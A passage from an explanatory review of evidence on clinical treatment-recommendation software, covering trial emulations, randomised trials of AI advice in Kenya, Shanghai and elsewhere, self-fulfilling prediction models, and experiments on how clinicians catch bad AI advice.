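*Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes*, which uses the same test, counts two results as agreeing if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, even if they favour different drugs. For example, if a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) and an emulation found 1.10 (0.85 to 1.42), Z would be about −1.6. The results would count as agreeing, but a recommender that followed the emulation would suggest the drug the trial did not favour. In the review, only half of the pairs met a stricter test that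 compared the direction of the effect and its statistical significance.

Results were also mixed in cancer. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, 9 of 21 emulations met both of the paper's criteria for agreement. These nine used a median of 80% of their target trials' entry rules, compared with 52% for the others.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the disagreements come mainly from differences in design rather than from an inherent weakness of observational data. The better results for close matches support this, but the researchers emulating the trials already knew what the trials had found. Only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, so some analysts may have adjusted their methods until their results matched the trials, or left failures unpublished. A developer comparing two drugs that no trial has compared has no known result to guide such adjustments.

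These comparisons also test average effects, while a treatment recommender has to estimate how effects differ between patients. Harrell argues that data too unreliable to estimate the average effect will almost certainly be too unreliable to estimate these differences. An emulation that estimates the average correctly may still be wrong about which patients benefit.

### Improving the average outcome

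Gutman and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate a treatment's effect correctly for every patient. They argue that where guidelines are unclear, a recommender only needs to give advice that, if followed, would produce better results on average than current practice does.

A recommender can tolerate some bias in its estimates of treatment effects. Suppose drug B is better than drug A by 8 points for one third of patients and by 1 point for another third, and worse by 6 points for the rest. If confounding makes B look 2 points worse than it is for everyone, the estimates will be 6, −1 and −8. The recommender will choose correctly for the first and last groups and wrongly for the middle group, which loses only 1 point per patient. Moderate errors change the choice only where the drugs are nearly equal, so they do little harm. But if confounding makes B look 7 points better than it is, the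 recommender will give it to everyone, including the third of patients for whom it is 6 points worse. Confounding may also be strongest for the sickest patients, for whom a wrong choice is most harmful.

Gutman and colleagues applied their approach to patients hospitalized with heart failure who developed kidney damage. Diuretics remove the fluid that builds up in heart failure but may worsen the kidney damage, and there are no clear guidelines on the dose. The researchers used 2,157 hospital stays to compare lowering the dose with keeping or raising it. They measured how far a blood test of kidney function returned to its earlier level. Of 530 stays reserved for testing, 461 involved patients who could plausibly have received either treatment.

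The researchers had unusually good reasons to think that few confounders were missing. They spent months discussing the decision with the doctors and watching them work, and found that the hospital's record system contained every factor the doctors mentioned. Some confounders could still be missing, because doctors may not notice everything that influences their decisions.

The researchers write that their results suggest the recommendations could improve patients' outcomes. But estimating an average improvement from records still requires assuming that no important confounder is missing, so this more modest aim doesn't fully resolve Harrell's objection.

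The estimate can also be wrong when nothing is missing. In the researchers' simulation, treatment effects were known and lower scores were better. Importance weighting gave one policy a score of −0.80, but its true score was −0.34, and the best possible policy scored only −0.52. A method that also modelled patients' outcomes came much closer, at −0.37. With real patients, the true score would be unknown. The researchers expect to improve their data further in a prospective trial.

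## Trials that measure what the advice does to patients

Estimates from patient records depend on knowing why doctors chose each treatment, but randomised trials don't. Researchers give the recommender to some clinicians or patients at random, leave the rest with usual care, and compare patient outcomes between the two groups. In a large trial, random assignment roughly balances the groups, even on factors missing from the records.

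Most such trials measure the effect of having the advice, which differs from the effect of the advised treatment. If the software recommends what the doctor would have done anyway, or the doctor ignores it, the patient's care stays the same. Roughly:

Effect of access = (share of patients whose care changes) × (average effect of the change on those patients)

Suppose a recommender changes the treatment of 10% of patients, and the change prevents a bad outcome in 5% of those patients. Access to the recommender then prevents 5 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients overall. Only a large trial could detect an effect that small, even though the new treatment was well worth having for the patients who got it.

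### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult in 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem the model finds. The officer can accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

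The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, because an officer treating both groups would apply anything they learned from the tool to patients in the comparison group. Fifty-two officers had the tool, and 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off. Between April and July 2025 the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, who did not know which group their officer was in.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

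Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result is also compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The tool looks slightly worse in the raw figures and slightly better in the adjusted ones. A likely reason is that the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. Adjusting for clinic is sensible, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of benefit. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients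 in the AI group and 29 in the other, which matters a little because each group had only about 100 failures.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A substantial increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but a useful benefit remains possible. If the tool did prevent 5 per 1,000, that would be one fewer failure for every 200 patients. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, so computing would cost about $8 per failure prevented.

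The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval for the odds ratio only just excludes a halving, but the interval for the absolute difference includes one, since it extends to 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, where the comparison group had 20. The trial was much too small to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths, of which there were 14 in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group. That would take more than 100,000 patients.

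The tool did improve officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate when the officer had the tool. Officers could copy the tool's text into their notes, so a better note didn't always reflect a better decision, although the University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, headed its news release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, or in how many people with newly diagnosed hypertension started a drug for it.

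An earlier study at Penda had more promising results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reported that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The findings of both studies may be right, because about 60% of the patients in the later trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up even after a poor prescription.

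Officers also followed the model's advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%, although the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving officers access to the advice, and it can't show how patients would have fared if officers had followed all of it.

### Scores on written cases

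Researchers have more often tested advice on written cases, which take an hour instead of months. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 American doctors questions about five cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned 46 doctors to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and 46 to use only the usual resources. The doctors had to say what to do next as they received new information at each step.

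Experts had written a scoring guide for each case. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case.

The guide awarded points for good answers but deducted none for bad ones, which favours longer answers. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Graders separately judged that 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the others.

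These results are evidence that GPT-4 helped doctors think of more of what experts consider important. They do not include patient outcomes, and the best decision often depends on details that are hard to cover in a scoring guide. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lump in the lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to return, and repeated scans for one with a short life expectancy. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) similarly concludes that studies of written cases do not establish that a tool works in actual care.

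Like other chatbots, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned mainly from text, not from patients' prescriptions and outcomes. Trials of these models therefore do not test whether software can learn good treatment from patient records, although the models may repeat confounded conclusions from their training text.

### Insulin doses learned from records

Insulin dosing is one of the easier follow-on treatments to learn from records. Hospital staff measure blood sugar several times a day, so the effect of a dose shows within hours. Doctors also base changes to the dose mainly on those readings.

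In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested iNCDSS, a system trained on patient records, at three hospitals in Shanghai. They randomised 149 inpatients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. For five days, 75 received insulin doses that the software recommended and doctors confirmed on their morning rounds. Senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses for the other 74. A sensor tracked each patient's blood sugar, but neither patients nor doctors used its readings.

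The main outcome was the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, an adjusted difference of 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0). This was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the software was at worst slightly poorer than the endocrinologists. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points, or nearly an hour and a half a day. The interval excluded a loss that large, so the software met the standard for non-inferiority, but the trial did not show that it was better.

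Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial, unlike the one in Kenya, came close to testing the advice itself. The comparison was demanding, since few hospital patients have a senior endocrinologist adjusting their insulin. On a general ward the software might offer more of an improvement, or it might do worse. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, serious infections or planned surgery, all of which make dosing harder.

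This is good evidence that software trained on records can match specialists at setting insulin doses for patients like these. But the endocrinologists had already chosen each patient's type of insulin regimen, and other diabetes drugs stayed the same during the trial. Learning from records which drug to add is much harder, because the important outcomes may take years to appear and doctors often don't record their reasons. Five days of readings also can't show whether patients will have fewer complications.

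An earlier randomised trial of insulin-adjustment software in people with type 1 diabetes had a similar result. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that patients' blood glucose was in the target range 50.2% of the time with the software and 51.6% with physicians. However, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different methods, so a good result for one system gives little reason to trust another.

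### Choosing an antidepressant

PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool from researchers at Oxford, ranks antidepressants for each patient based on their symptoms, other illnesses, past treatment and the side effects they most want to avoid. Its developers planned to combine data from randomised trials with British general practice records.

The researchers randomised 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or usual care. HCPLive (2026) reports that after eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients in the tool group (17%) had stopped their treatment for any reason, compared with 69 of 252 under usual care (27%). The adjusted relative risk was 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88). These counts leave out 30 patients from the tool group and 17 from the usual care group. If all 47 had also stopped, the rates would be 26% and 32%, a smaller gap in the same direction.

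Staying on an antidepressant is an imperfect sign that it works. In the Boston antidepressant study, it partly reflected doctors' prescribing habits. Randomisation in the PETRUSHKA trial should balance those habits between the groups, and the tool also improved patients' symptoms at 24 weeks, according to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*. But patients may stay on a drug longer because somebody asked what they wanted, and a comparison with usual care can't separate that effect from the algorithm's. To separate the two, researchers could ask every patient about side effects but show the algorithm's ranking to only half of the doctors.

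### What each stage of testing can reveal

Developers can catch many faults, such as a blood result that arrives too late, by testing in stages before they run a large, expensive trial.

| Stage | What happens | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Researchers run the software on old records, preferably from another hospital too | Poor predictions, coding mistakes, doses that break safety rules | Hidden confounding |
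| Silent running | The software runs beside usual care with its advice hidden | Late or missing data, patients unlike those in the training records | How clinicians react, whether the advice helps |
| Small supervised use | A few clinicians use it while researchers watch | Confusing screens, misread advice, obvious harm | Rare harms, small benefits |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the advice | Advice that does harm or no good on average | Rare harms, effects in other places or of later versions |
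| Monitoring | The hospital tracks advice, treatments and outcomes | New technical faults, changes in patients, some rare harms | Harm that shows only against a comparison group |

Two checklists set out what researchers should report. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small supervised studies and covers who used the system, how they used it and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials and includes the software version, how the software handled input data and how people worked with its output, among other details. A study that follows a checklist is easier to judge, but the software it tests may still be unsafe.

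The development of RL-DITR, another system that recommends insulin doses, shows how evidence can accumulate. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes training it on the records of 12,981 inpatients. One part predicts a patient's blood sugar. The other learns which doses to recommend by trying them out on those predictions, while also learning to stay close to what doctors prescribed.

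On old records, the system's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units. Patients whose doctors gave close to the recommended dose had better blood sugar, but this is weak evidence because Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in sepsis with a policy that chose doses at random.

Next, an expert panel judged doses for 40 patients without knowing whether software or a doctor had suggested them. The software's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. The researchers then installed the software in a hospital and had endocrinologists assess its advice for 20 patients at the bedside. On the second review, the endocrinologists adopted 77.5% of its plans.

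Finally, 16 patients received doses guided by the software for five days. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had an episode of severely low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group. Patients who enter hospital because of high blood sugar usually improve with regular meals and daily dose changes, whoever sets the doses, so the software may have contributed little to the improvement. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and recommend a large randomised one.

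### When the advice changes the data

Once a hospital has adopted a recommender, its advice influences the outcomes in the patient records. This makes monitoring harder than it looks, even though the outcomes are already recorded. The next training set will also include treatments the software recommended.

Suppose doctors give drug A to 60% of patients and drug B to the rest, and a system trained to imitate them recommends A for everyone. If doctors then accept half of the recommendations that differ from their own choice, both the share of patients given A and the system's agreement with doctors rise from 60% to 80%. This increase in agreement provides no new evidence about either drug.

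Retraining on outcomes may not help either. In the 1,000-patient example, the outcome predictor without severity data recommended A for everyone because it estimated a 15.3% risk on A and 33% on B. Once doctors follow it, the risk on A rises to 26%. The hospital notices and retrains the model, which corrects the estimate for A. The estimate for B stays at 33% because no new patient has taken B. The model therefore keeps recommending A, although B's true risk is 19%.

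The rise from 15.3% to 26% was a warning, but a model can also harm patients without such a warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a harmful model can still rank patients by risk as well as it did before, or better.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer that has returned, and doctors give all of them an intensive second-line treatment. Of the 200 patients with a genetic marker, 40% die within a year, compared with 10% of the other 800. A model trained on these records forecasts the same death rates for new patients. Doctors see the 40% forecast, decide that the treatment isn't worth its side effects for patients with the marker, and stop giving it to them. But the treatment had been helping, and without it 60% of them die within a year.

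| | Before doctors use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with the marker (200 patients) | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| Deaths without the marker (800 patients) | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| AUC of the model | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Forty more patients die, but the AUC improves because the patients the model ranked as high risk now die even more often. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would miss the harm.

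Comparing the predicted death rate with the actual one would show that something had changed. But the hospital might conclude that its recent patients were sicker, and retrain the model. The retrained model would accurately forecast a 60% death rate, which would seem to confirm that these patients are beyond help. Since none of them receives the intensive treatment any more, the new records would contain no evidence that it works.

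A model that helps patients can appear to fail. If doctors had responded to the 40% forecast with an extra treatment that cut the death rate to 10%, they would have saved 60 lives, but the AUC would have dropped to 0.5, no better than guessing. A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts, so it doesn't help them decide on treatment.

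### Keeping a comparison group

A hospital can start by logging every piece of advice with the software version, the data the software used, what the doctor did and the reason for any override. Analysts can then tell which prescriptions the software may have influenced and treat them differently when they retrain it. If doctors enter their own plans before they see the advice, analysts can also see how often it changed a decision.

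Logs alone aren't enough to determine whether the advice helps patients. If doctors override the advice mostly for their sickest patients, the patients whose doctors follow it would do better even if it were useless. This is also confounding by indication, but it arises from the decision to follow the advice rather than the decision to prescribe.

To avoid this, a hospital can keep a randomised comparison going. It can switch the advice off for randomly chosen clinicians or weeks, or introduce the software to its clinics in random order. Clinicians may remember what they learned while the advice was on, which makes alternating weeks less reliable than separate groups of clinicians. The hospital also needs to check that only the assigned clinicians have access to the advice. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some officers who should not have had it.

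In the cancer example, the hospital could have kept giving the intensive treatment to a random 10% of patients with the marker. In a year, about 8 of those 20 patients (40%) would die, compared with 108 of the other 180 (60%). With only 20 patients in one group, that difference could still be chance. An even split would probably show within a year which option was better, but more patients would miss out on it.

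Randomising is easiest to justify when nobody knows which option is better, as with many second-line drugs. It also gives developers new records in which a doctor's unrecorded reasons did not determine the treatment. Once a trial has shown that the advice clearly helps, withholding it becomes hard to defend, but the hospital can still compare a new version with the current one.

### Software that changes every month

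Software may change many times before a trial of it appears in print. Ying and colleagues began recruiting in October 2021 and published in May 2025. The journal accepted the Kenyan paper in June 2026, more than a year after the trial began, and stronger language models were available by then. Agweyu and colleagues accept that newer versions will probably reason better and describe their result as a "temporal benchmark".

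However, most of the delay came after the patients had taken part. The Kenyan team enrolled more than 9,000 people in 12 weeks and followed each of them for two weeks. Researchers could make the results of such trials available much sooner by releasing them before a journal publishes them.

A stronger model might not have helped these patients much more, because most of them might have recovered anyway, or officers might have had reasons for setting the alerts aside. A new version's higher score on written cases can't rule out these possibilities.

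The objection is stronger for general-purpose chatbots than for software that recommends drugs. The effects of a diabetes drug do not change from month to month, so a developer can freeze one version of the software for the length of a trial without losing much. But a trial that counts heart attacks may take five years, and few developers will leave their software unchanged for that long. They could measure an earlier outcome such as blood sugar, but they would risk favouring a drug that lowers blood sugar without preventing heart attacks.

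If the software changes often, a hospital could run a randomised trial comparing each major update with the version it replaces. This would show whether the new version is better than the old one. To find out whether either version is better than no software, the hospital would need some clinicians to keep working without it.

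## Experiments on clinicians who review treatment advice

Trials of treatment recommenders are slow and still uncommon, so hospitals often rely on a simpler safeguard in which the software only advises and a clinician makes the final decision. This protects patients only if clinicians can recognise bad advice. They also have to accept good advice for the software to be useful. Several experiments have tested how clinicians respond to advice that is wrong or unusual.

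Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as a recommendation for a drug that the patient's heart disease makes risky. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a system that imitates doctors who underuse SGLT2 inhibitors may suggest nothing for a patient who needs one. A doctor who has come to expect prompts may then assume that the patient's treatment needs no change.

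None of the experiments below tested for omissions, because the software gave advice in every case where clinicians had access to it.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients who had already tried an SSRI that did not work. The clinicians saw 17 cases in random order, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation. The researchers chose the recommendations, eight good and four bad, but presented them as the output of a machine-learning model. For one patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, the bad recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure.

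Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician picked.

| Advice | Average score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381) |
| Good | 0.384 (0.365 to 0.403) |
| Bad | 0.299 (0.275 to 0.322) |

Bad advice lowered the average score by 0.058, while good advice raised it by 0.027, an increase that could be due to chance. If both figures are right, about 68% of the advice has to be good for the average score to match the score without advice. In the experiment, two-thirds of the advice was good, and the average score with advice (0.356) was almost the same as without it.

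The clinicians were about as confident in their choices after bad advice as after no advice (3.62 and 3.67 on a five-point scale). But they rated bad advice as slightly less helpful than good advice, so some of them may have sensed a problem.

Some recommendations came with an explanation. One type listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation, another gave experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, and a third was a placebo that stated only that the advice was based on diagnosis codes. None of the explanations significantly improved the clinicians' choices, whether the advice was good or bad. The average score was lowest, at 0.262, when bad advice came with a list of patient features, and only this combination was significantly worse than no advice. The paper reports no other significant differences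 between the types of explanation, so the result only suggests that such a list makes bad advice more persuasive.

Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. But the clinicians who were more familiar with it also scored lower. A clinician who rejects nearly all advice avoids bad recommendations but also misses good ones.

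The scores measure agreement with experts, and patients might have done equally well on several of the drugs. Jacobs and colleagues also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how much to trust any one model. In a clinic they would have more chance to learn this, at least from mistakes whose effects appear quickly.

### Sepsis doses that differ from usual practice

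Two other experiments used advice from the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each. Each case came with either no help, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

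Doctors who saw the AI's dose and doctors who had no help with the same patient prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour. When the AI also explained its dose, the difference was 85 ml, so the explanation did not increase the AI's influence. Doctors who said they found the explanation useful did not follow the advice more closely. Seeing colleagues' doses had less effect (70 ml, not statistically significant), but this doesn't show that doctors trust software more than each other, because the AI and the colleagues recommended different amounts.

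The doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without advice, so they do not seem to have spent extra time checking it. The study shows that advice changes prescriptions, but not whether the changes would help or harm, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they chose treatments for four patients taken from real records, one without advice and three with it. The researchers retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and looked for moments when its advice differed from what doctors had usually done.

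Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated, accepting one part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying another. For example, one gave fluid first and planned to add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluid didn't work. Three either followed a recommendation completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of the advice every time. Seniority did not explain these differences.

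The clinicians' decisions matched the advice on both drugs about 42% of the time when they could see it and 33% when they could not. Explanations made the advice seem more useful but did not make clinicians more likely to follow it. Clinicians agreed with the choice that a majority of senior physicians made unaided 63% of the time without advice and 50% of the time with it. With so few decisions, that drop could be due to chance, or it could mean that advice unsettles clinicians without persuading them to choose the recommended treatment.

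The clinicians did catch one fault in the system. The third of its five fluid levels was only 75 ml over four hours, which anyone who regularly orders fluids could see was too little to matter. One clinician compared it to "sprinkling water on her". The level was so low because the levels are based on the recorded doses, and patients received little fluid in most four-hour blocks.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

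In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) later tested in a more realistic setting whether doctors would stop dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses before and after seeing advice that the researchers had written. Four recommendations were safe, and two were far too high or far too low. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

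The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe doses rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Only two physicians, both junior, changed their minds when the nurse argued against their decision, and both agreed to let an unsafe dose through.

These results are fairly reassuring about extreme errors, but physicians would also stop many safe recommendations. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the same rates, physicians would stop about 8 of the 10, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, and physicians might become less watchful if nearly all the advice they saw was safe.

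The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data looked more at the software's screen when the advice was unsafe. They did not look more at its explanations, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. They may not have needed to, because the experiment tested errors that most doctors could recognise. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

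### Comparing clinicians, AI and the two together

Clinicians who review software's advice often make no better decisions than the clinician or the software would make alone. In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, published in the Hindustan Times, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. Gupta does not name the analysis or say what the studies measured, so the seven-point difference is hard to interpret.

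A clinician using the software can be compared with the clinician alone, to measure whether the software helps, or with the software alone, to measure whether the clinician's review helps. If the clinician alone is right 70% of the time, the software alone 80% and the clinician using the software 77%, patients benefit when the clinician gets the software. But the clinician's review makes the final decisions slightly less accurate than the software's recommendations, because the clinician overrules more good recommendations than bad ones.

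Research outside medicine has found something similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. A reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that this is too pessimistic because the experiments took too little account of how people learn. The objection is reasonable for tasks where people soon find out whether they were right, but a doctor who adds a second diabetes drug may never find out whether another one would have prevented a heart attack.

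Most of the medical evidence concerns diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found fewer studies of treatment decisions than of diagnosis, and most studies measured short-term performance instead of patients' outcomes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on language models as preliminary and highly uncertain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, found that physicians with AI did about as well as the AI alone (odds ratio 1.24, interval 0.45 to 3.44), but the interval is wide enough to include a large difference in either direction.

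### Why confounded advice is hard to catch

In the experiments with planted errors, the planted advice was bad by other doctors' standards. A model trained on confounded records can give wrong advice that meets those standards because it repeats a habit doctors share. Reviewers compare a recommendation with what they would normally do, so they can catch advice that departs from usual practice, but a shared error looks correct to them.

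The example of 1,000 patients whose first drug has failed shows how this can harm patients. Drug B is better for everyone, but doctors usually give it only to the severely ill. The table shows the results when a reviewer rejects any advice that differs from usual practice, for one outcome predictor trained on records without severity and one trained on records with it.

| Model and patient | Advice | Usual practice | What the reviewer does |
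|---|---|---|---|
| Without severity, severe patient | A | B | Gives B and prevents harm |
| Without severity, mild patient | A | A | Accepts A, though B is better |
| With severity, severe patient | B | B | Accepts B |
| With severity, mild patient | B | A | Gives A and loses the benefit |

If doctors followed the first model's advice, 260 patients would have a bad outcome, compared with 190 if they followed the second model's. With this reviewer, both models lead to 220 bad outcomes. She prevents all the extra harm from the first model's advice to severely ill patients, but she also prevents patients from getting any of the second model's benefit.

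Clinicians who review treatment advice often have no way to tell an error from an improvement. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, eight clinicians expected the software to follow the sepsis guidelines, and one rejected its advice because "We never jump straight to vasopressors". The researchers point out that nobody can know whether the advice was better for that patient. Festor and colleagues call a version of this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on usual care must sometimes recommend something unusual, and doctors then have to separate its better recommendations from its harmful ones without knowing the reasons for them.

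Requiring agreement with guidelines would help where the guidelines rest on trials. It would help much less with second-line drugs, because the guidelines often leave the choice open. A senior colleague giving a second opinion can catch a junior doctor's slip, but will approve a habit they share. In the 1980s, for example, a panel of cardiologists would probably have approved giving flecainide after a heart attack.

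### What clinicians know that the record leaves out

A common argument for clinician review is that clinicians can see and ask about things that never reach the record. In Sivaraman's study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to test whether more fluid would help. One said this would give better data than the algorithm had. Participants couldn't examine patients in this experiment or in the other studies, which used written cases, so these experiments may underestimate what doctors can do at the bedside.

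Bedside knowledge is most useful when it shows that the advice does not fit the patient. A doctor may know that a high potassium reading came from a damaged blood sample, or that a patient will not inject himself. In the example above, doctors who judge severity by eye can correct the model that lacks severity data, because they know that the patient is severely ill and that severely ill patients do better on B.

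Often a doctor knows a fact about the patient that the tool ignored, but not how ignoring it distorted the comparison between treatments. In the hypertension example, thiazides appear to prevent heart attacks only because doctors avoid giving them to frail patients. A doctor can see that her patient is not frail, but that doesn't tell her that the patient's risk of a heart attack is the same on a thiazide as on amlodipine. To work that out, she would have to know that the tool ignored frailty and that other doctors had considered it when prescribing.

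A doctor reviewing the software's advice can also count a fact twice. If the recommended dose already accounts for a patient's kidney disease and the doctor lowers it further for the same reason, the patient may get too little. One clinician in Sivaraman's study assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, then found that the explanation didn't mention it and had to guess what the recommendation was based on.

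### What a useful review needs

All four experiments on treatment advice included explanations that listed the patient features said to have influenced the software. Such a list can reveal a wrong input, such as an old weight. It doesn't show whether the patients who received each treatment were otherwise alike, which is what a reviewer needs to know to judge confounded advice. A more useful display for the patient with high blood pressure might read:

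"Of 4,000 similar patients, 2,500 added a thiazide and 1,500 added amlodipine. Within five years, 4.8% of the thiazide group and 7.2% of the amlodipine group had a heart attack. We adjusted for age, blood pressure and kidney function. The records do not include information on frailty, and doctors often avoid thiazides in frail patients."

This invented text gives the comparison behind the advice, the number of similar patients who received each option, and a known reason for prescribing that is missing from the data. It should also give the uncertainty in both rates. A doctor could see from it that frailty might explain the difference, but not how much of it. To write the last sentence, developers would have to ask prescribers about their reasons, as Gutman and colleagues did for diuretics, and they still couldn't list a reason that nobody had thought of.

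The number of patients who received each treatment shows how much evidence there is for it, but doctors may read that number as a sign of which treatment their colleagues prefer. Sivaraman's team tried a chart that showed how often clinicians had chosen each of five treatments. One participant gave up a plan to restart vasopressors partly because few others had done so. Three other participants worried that the chart would steer inexperienced doctors towards common mistakes. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing the counts only as a measure of how reliable each estimate is.

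A doctor who receives 40 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to check each one will spend 80 minutes on review. If a hospital doesn't provide that time, doctors will rush their approvals, so it may do better to show recommendations only for decisions where the evidence is strong and the choice matters.

Doctors also need the power to refuse recommendations. If accepting one takes a click and refusing it takes a written justification, tired doctors will accept more of them. They will also accept more if managers treat a high acceptance rate as a target. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well doctors review recommendations. In the Shanghai insulin trial, doctors adopted nearly every recommendation, but they could have done so because they reviewed the advice carefully and found it excellent, or because they approved everything.

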